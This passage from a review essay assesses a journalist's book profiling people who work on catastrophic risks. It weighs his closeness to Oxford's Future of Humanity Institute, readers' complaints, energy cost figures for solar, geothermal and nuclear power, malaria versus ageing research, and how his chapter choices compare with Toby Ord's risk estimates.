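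The changes Ough made between the Asterisk article and the book are better evidence of whether he went easy on his subjects. Some of them make FHI look better. The article says near the start that insiders regarded the institute as "needlessly difficult to deal with", and the book chapter drops this, although it later mentions a similar reputation. Ough also cut a story about a SIM card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the philosophy faculty to pay the monthly bill. He added a sarcastic passage about the AI research group that Oxford announced within four months of closing FHI, describing the group as much like the old institute except for "an entirely new set of staff" and more deference to classical philosophy.

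Other changes go the opposite way. The book adds Carla Cremer's attack on the quality of FHI's research and the suggestion that Bostrom may have done harm by alerting AI executives to the power of the technology. The chapter also quotes more of the 1996 email, including Bostrom's explanation of why he believed what he had written, which the article only summarises. A writer who wanted to protect Bostrom would have left these out. Ough seems to have grown both fonder of the institute and more willing to include criticism of it as he expanded the piece.

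### What closeness gave Ough and what it cost

Ough benefited from knowing these people. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed him the resignation letter he had sent to Bostrom. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, described how a university IT worker who had come to take back his computer told him that FHI was to close. Ough had first visited the institute in the mid-2010s as a newspaper reporter, and in the chapter he makes fun of himself for having been "breathless" about it. He also had contacts well beyond Oxford. David Wood, who interviewed him for London Futurists and works in a neighbouring field, found that some of the people in the book were new to him.

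The drawback is clearest in the dispute between FHI and the university. Ough quotes at least nine former members of the institute by name, but nobody who speaks for the philosophy faculty. He did seek a response, but Chris Timpson, the faculty chair under whom FHI staff thought relations had got worse, declined to comment, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with the statement it had already published. Readers therefore learn that FHI staff suspected the faculty of sabotaging a plan to move the institute to the physics department, but get no reply from the faculty. Oxford is mostly to blame for that gap, but Ough's own language also favours FHI. When the institute closes, he writes in his own voice, "scattered are the jewels", echoing Bostrom's comparison of his researchers to jewels in need of a special setting.

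Ough is not a spokesman for the field. When Li asked what a second book about catastrophic risks would cover, Ough said he would probably write about whether the West was still on the right track, and admitted that this might not count as a global catastrophic risk. He does have friends in the field besides Gavin, and on the Forum he recommended the work of "my friends at the Meaning Alignment Institute", a group interested in AI that helps people lead fulfilling lives.

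The publisher's note on Ough says that after leaving The Telegraph he worked for a philanthropic advice organisation that aims to "find and fund" the best solutions to severe problems, but it doesn't name the organisation. Several groups in the book depend on donations, and without the name readers cannot find out whether his employer had advised anyone to give them money. There may be no conflict of interest, and Ough or HarperCollins could easily settle the matter.

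## Is the book too hopeful, and does it choose the right risks?

Like Gavin, Matthew Tortora praised the book's good cheer in his Goodreads review, posted in February 2026. His reason was practical. A few years earlier he had read *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, describes the existential risks facing humanity and estimates the odds of each. Tortora now mostly takes back his fairly negative review of it, but he still thinks Ord left readers with a great many possible catastrophes and "no remedy". He found the remedies in Ough's book and recommends reading both.

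This is a little hard on Ord, who devotes a chapter to how humanity could protect itself and ends with a list of policy recommendations. But Ough can describe people already at work, and NASA hitting an asteroid and changing its course is more reassuring than a proposal. Some of his other remedies are less proven. Nobody has ever made a supervolcano safer, and a reader who meets that idea two chapters after the asteroid could easily put too much faith in it.

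W.S. Luk, reviewing the book in July 2025, also found it "lively and optimistic", but preferred its less glamorous parts, especially Rose Gottemoeller's "exhausting" efforts to negotiate nuclear reductions with Russia. Luk was sceptical of some of the people in the book. Luk thought Ough concentrated on government experts and chief executives, and was too confident "that existing social systems can handle future crises".

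The later history of Gottemoeller's treaty supports Luk. New START, the product of patient diplomacy, limited how many long-range nuclear weapons America and Russia could deploy. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, seven months after the book came out.

Luk's description fits other chapters less well. For the chapter on whistleblowers, Ough interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and whose story gives readers little reason to trust chief executives. The British successes that Ough praised on the Forum were also new bodies outside the normal bureaucracy. He seems to have more faith in talented people who are given freedom to work than in existing institutions. That view is still optimistic, and his chapter on FHI shows how this approach can go wrong.

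### Technology and regulation

An unnamed Goodreads reviewer, writing on 16 August 2025, enjoyed the first few chapters but came to feel that Ough saw technology as the solution to everything. The reviewer gave energy as the main example, saying that Ough "talks up" nuclear and geothermal power but is dismissive of solar power and batteries, even though he admits that solar has become very cheap. The reviewer also complained that better regulation and market-based approaches were "not covered at all".

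"Not at all" is too strong, because the chapters on arms control, pandemic diplomacy and AI governance are about rules and the people who make them. Ough also told Forum users that anyone trying to get something done usually has to convince governments to take it seriously, and gave wastewater monitoring for disease as an example. But in the same answer he guessed that a lot of useful equipment against pandemics probably "just hasn't quite been invented yet", which is the kind of thinking the reader objects to. His outline of the two energy chapters is also mostly about machines and the people building them, and mentions no carbon tax, subsidy or planning rule.

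### Electricity at all hours

Ough has a good reason to look beyond solar panels, which produce nothing at night and little in a northern winter. Engineers call a source of electricity "firm" if it can supply power whenever people need it. In his outline, Ough describes attempts to create "clean firm power" and says geothermal could at last contribute to "baseload", the part of demand that never goes away. The relevant price of solar power is therefore its price with enough batteries to cover the night, not its low price at noon.

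Ember, an energy think tank, published an estimate of that price in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), less than a month before the book came out. In Las Vegas, for example, 6 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels and a 17 gigawatt-hour battery could get 97 per cent of the way to a constant supply of 1 GW throughout the year. Each megawatt-hour (MWh), about four months' electricity for a typical British home, would cost $104. In Birmingham, solar panels and batteries would get only 62 per cent of the way.

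Prices have fallen further since. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *24/7 renewables*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, modelled solar plants with enough batteries to meet 95 per cent of a constant demand. At good sites, the cost fell from more than $100 per MWh in 2020 to between $54 and $82 in 2025. The cost in Nevada was higher, at $113, because financing and grid connections are more expensive in the United States.

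These figures leave out the hardest part of the problem. Each extra percentage point of reliability costs more than the last, and Dardour and colleagues tested each site against only one year of weather, which may not have included the worst run of dark, still days. But no country needs every power station to run constantly. Wind farms, dams and cables to neighbouring regions can fill gaps, so a national grid could usually reach the same reliability for less.

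Geothermal power is available around the clock, but it has not become cheap. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that its average cost is 53 per cent higher than in 2010, while solar's is 89 per cent lower. Conventional plants also need natural reservoirs of hot water, which are rare. Enhanced geothermal systems avoid this need by fracturing hot rock and pumping fluid through it. pv magazine's *National lab projects enhanced geothermal cost could decline to $100/MWh by 2035* (2026) puts their present cost at about $140/MWh.

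| Source of electricity | Cost per MWh | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind alone | $33 | Dardour and colleagues |
| Solar alone | $44 | Dardour and colleagues |
| Solar with batteries, good sites | $54 to $82 | Dardour and colleagues |
| Geothermal, world average | $89 | Dardour and colleagues |
| Enhanced geothermal | about $140 | pv magazine |
| Nuclear | $182 | Ember |

The estimates come from different methods, so small gaps between them mean little. Comparisons of building costs can mislead too. A kilowatt of geothermal capacity costs $5,997 to install, nine times as much as a kilowatt of solar panels at $667. But Dardour and colleagues report that new geothermal plants produce 85 per cent of what they would at constant full power, and solar plants only 16 per cent. Per kilowatt of average output, geothermal therefore costs about $7,100 and solar about $4,200, before the cost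 of batteries. This narrower gap makes Ough's case for geothermal better than the installation costs suggest.

It also depends heavily on forecasts. The American laboratory behind the $140 figure expects enhanced geothermal to cost as much as $100 in 2035. The International Energy Agency's *Technology breakthroughs are unlocking geothermal energy’s vast potential* says the cost could fall to around $50 by then, provided that governments give investors clear, long-term rules. So even the optimistic forecast for Ough's favourite technology relies on good regulation, which the Goodreads reader wanted him to discuss.

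Very little of this technology is in use. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a think tank with industry backing, counted less than 10 megawatts (MW) of enhanced geothermal capacity operating worldwide, and no commercial projects in superhot rock, the very deep, hot rock that Quaise hopes to reach. The IEA's *Investment in next-generation geothermal is surging. Policies are key to further growth* (2026) describes a burst of financing. The first big test is Cape Station in Utah, which Fervo Energy, its developer, expects to reach about 100 MW by early 2027 (*Fervo's flagship next-generation geothermal development*). The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, had listed the plant's first unit for June 2026, but Fervo now promises first power late in the year.

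Britain has also started to produce geothermal power. The Crisis Response Journal reported that a plant at United Downs in Cornwall began supplying the grid on 26 February 2026. Ough visited a Cornish site in about 2022, though it may not have been this one. One of the plant's wells is more than 5,000 metres deep, but GEO ExPro's *How to explain the low energy output* gives the plant's expected output as only 2 MW. In *UK's first geothermal power plant*, Mark Ireland, a geoscientist at Newcastle University, doubts that it will change household bills soon. He sees far more potential in using underground heat to warm buildings.

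Solar power is growing on a much larger scale. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that world solar output rose by 636 terawatt-hours, or 30 per cent, in 2025. Spread evenly over the year, that is equivalent to adding a United Downs every quarter of an hour. Construction also began that year on just over 12 GW of nuclear reactors, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). If those reactors run 90 per cent of the time once finished, they will produce about 95 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a seventh of what solar added in 2025.

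Batteries installed in 2025 could move only 14 per cent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. But Ember also found that battery costs fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and then by 45 per cent in 2025. Ough finished writing before most of the second fall, so it is understandable that he underrated batteries, but the trend was already clear enough to make dismissing them unwise.

The reader is therefore right about sunny countries, but Ough has a better case in cloudy ones. Even in Britain, wind covers much of the gap. Dardour and colleagues cite an estimate that sun and wind are both low on only 2 per cent of days, and they point out that most of the world's people live in regions with strong sun or wind. Nuclear and geothermal power look most necessary to someone planning for a British winter, so Ough's neglect of solar may come partly from seeing the world from a rich country,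 which is the reader's other complaint.

### Ageing and malaria

The reader gave the final chapter as an example of this. They found it interesting but were irritated that Ough "didn't even briefly acknowledge" how much longer people in many countries would live if they had decent health care and protection from diseases like malaria.

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Insecticide-treated bed nets cost a few dollars each, and in trials they cut deaths from all causes among young children by about a sixth. A child saved at two who lives to 65 gains 63 years, but the effect on average life expectancy is smaller. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 40 million births a year, so if malaria kills 450,000 young children there annually, ending it would save about one child in 90 and add around eight months to life expectancy. Basic care in general could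 do much more, because people in the countries with the shortest lives die some 30 years earlier, on average, than people in Japan, and they are not ageing fast enough to explain that gap.

Researchers on ageing have no comparable results yet. Drugs such as rapamycin can make mice live a tenth longer or more, but nobody has shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing, and a trial that measured this directly would take decades. The possible benefit is still very large. Ageing is behind most deaths worldwide, and a drug that gave everyone two more years would raise life expectancy more than ending malaria would, even in Africa. A journalist can reasonably find that exciting, but writing about longer lives without mentioning the methods that already work is harder to justify.

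Ageing is also an odd choice for a book about catastrophes. Ough introduces it in his outline as "the one that'll get us all in the end", but the publisher describes the book as covering "imminent dangers to the human race", and ageing has never been one. It causes a steady toll of individual deaths, as malaria does, so either both qualify for a chapter or neither does.

Ough probably included ageing because many of the people he writes about care about it. But many effective altruists also care about malaria, and pay for bed nets because they accept Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child. He could have mentioned malaria and still been writing about the same people.

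### What a book of profiles can leave out

Yates Buckley recommended the book in an August 2025 review because there are too few books on the subject, but thought Ough had a narrow view of risk and ignored some "more conventional but realistic" dangers. Buckley doesn't name any, so the objection is hard to test. A reader called joan was slightly more specific in December, predicting that the world would end in "a banal mugging" rather than a bang, and that the book's "universalist liberals" could not foresee it. This seems to mean some kind of social decay. Ough might have some sympathy with this view, since he wants to ask in his next book whether the West is on the right track.

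Ough could fairly reply that a book of profiles has to be selective. On the Forum, he advised people writing about EA to tell "stories about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake", and his own cast includes a renegade, a doubted prophet and a whistleblower. This is a sensible way to choose characters, but Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* show how far the resulting choice of risks can differ from a ranking by danger.

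| Danger | Ord's odds of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Chapters in Ough's book |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 2, including geothermal power |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 2 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 3 |

Ord thinks AI is a thousand times as likely as all natural hazards together to ruin humanity's future, yet Ough gives three chapters to each. Ord's numbers are personal judgements, open to the same doubts as p(doom), but no plausible set of odds would match Ough's chapter list, so it makes little sense to read the list as a ranking. Most complaints about missing subjects depend on reading it that way. Ough did not have to include a chapter on malaria, or on any other subject Buckley had in mind.

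The need to select material doesn't excuse Ough's dismissal of solar power and batteries, which is a judgement about energy and could be wrong. Nor does it answer Luk's complaint about misplaced confidence, which concerns how Ough treats the people he chose. He could also easily have added a sentence on malaria. Omissions matter more when readers are new to a subject, because they can't tell what is missing. Luk and Buckley both call the book a good starting point, and Tortora calls it "a terrific introduction to the field".

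Buckley's other complaint is that Ough "does not dive into the ethical paradoxes" of existential risk. Bostrom's work offers a good example. He has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives, or ten thousand trillion. If those lives count as much as present ones, cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100 million is worth 10^16 ÷ 10^8, or 100 million lives. That is more than 160 years of malaria deaths at the present rate. Accepting this sum seems to mean letting children die of malaria to pay for a barely measurable reduction in the risk of extinction, but anyone who rejects it has to explain why future people count for less or why such small probabilities should be ignored. Anyone deciding whether to fund the people in this book faces the same choice, and Ough, who interviewed Bostrom, was well placed to ask him about it.
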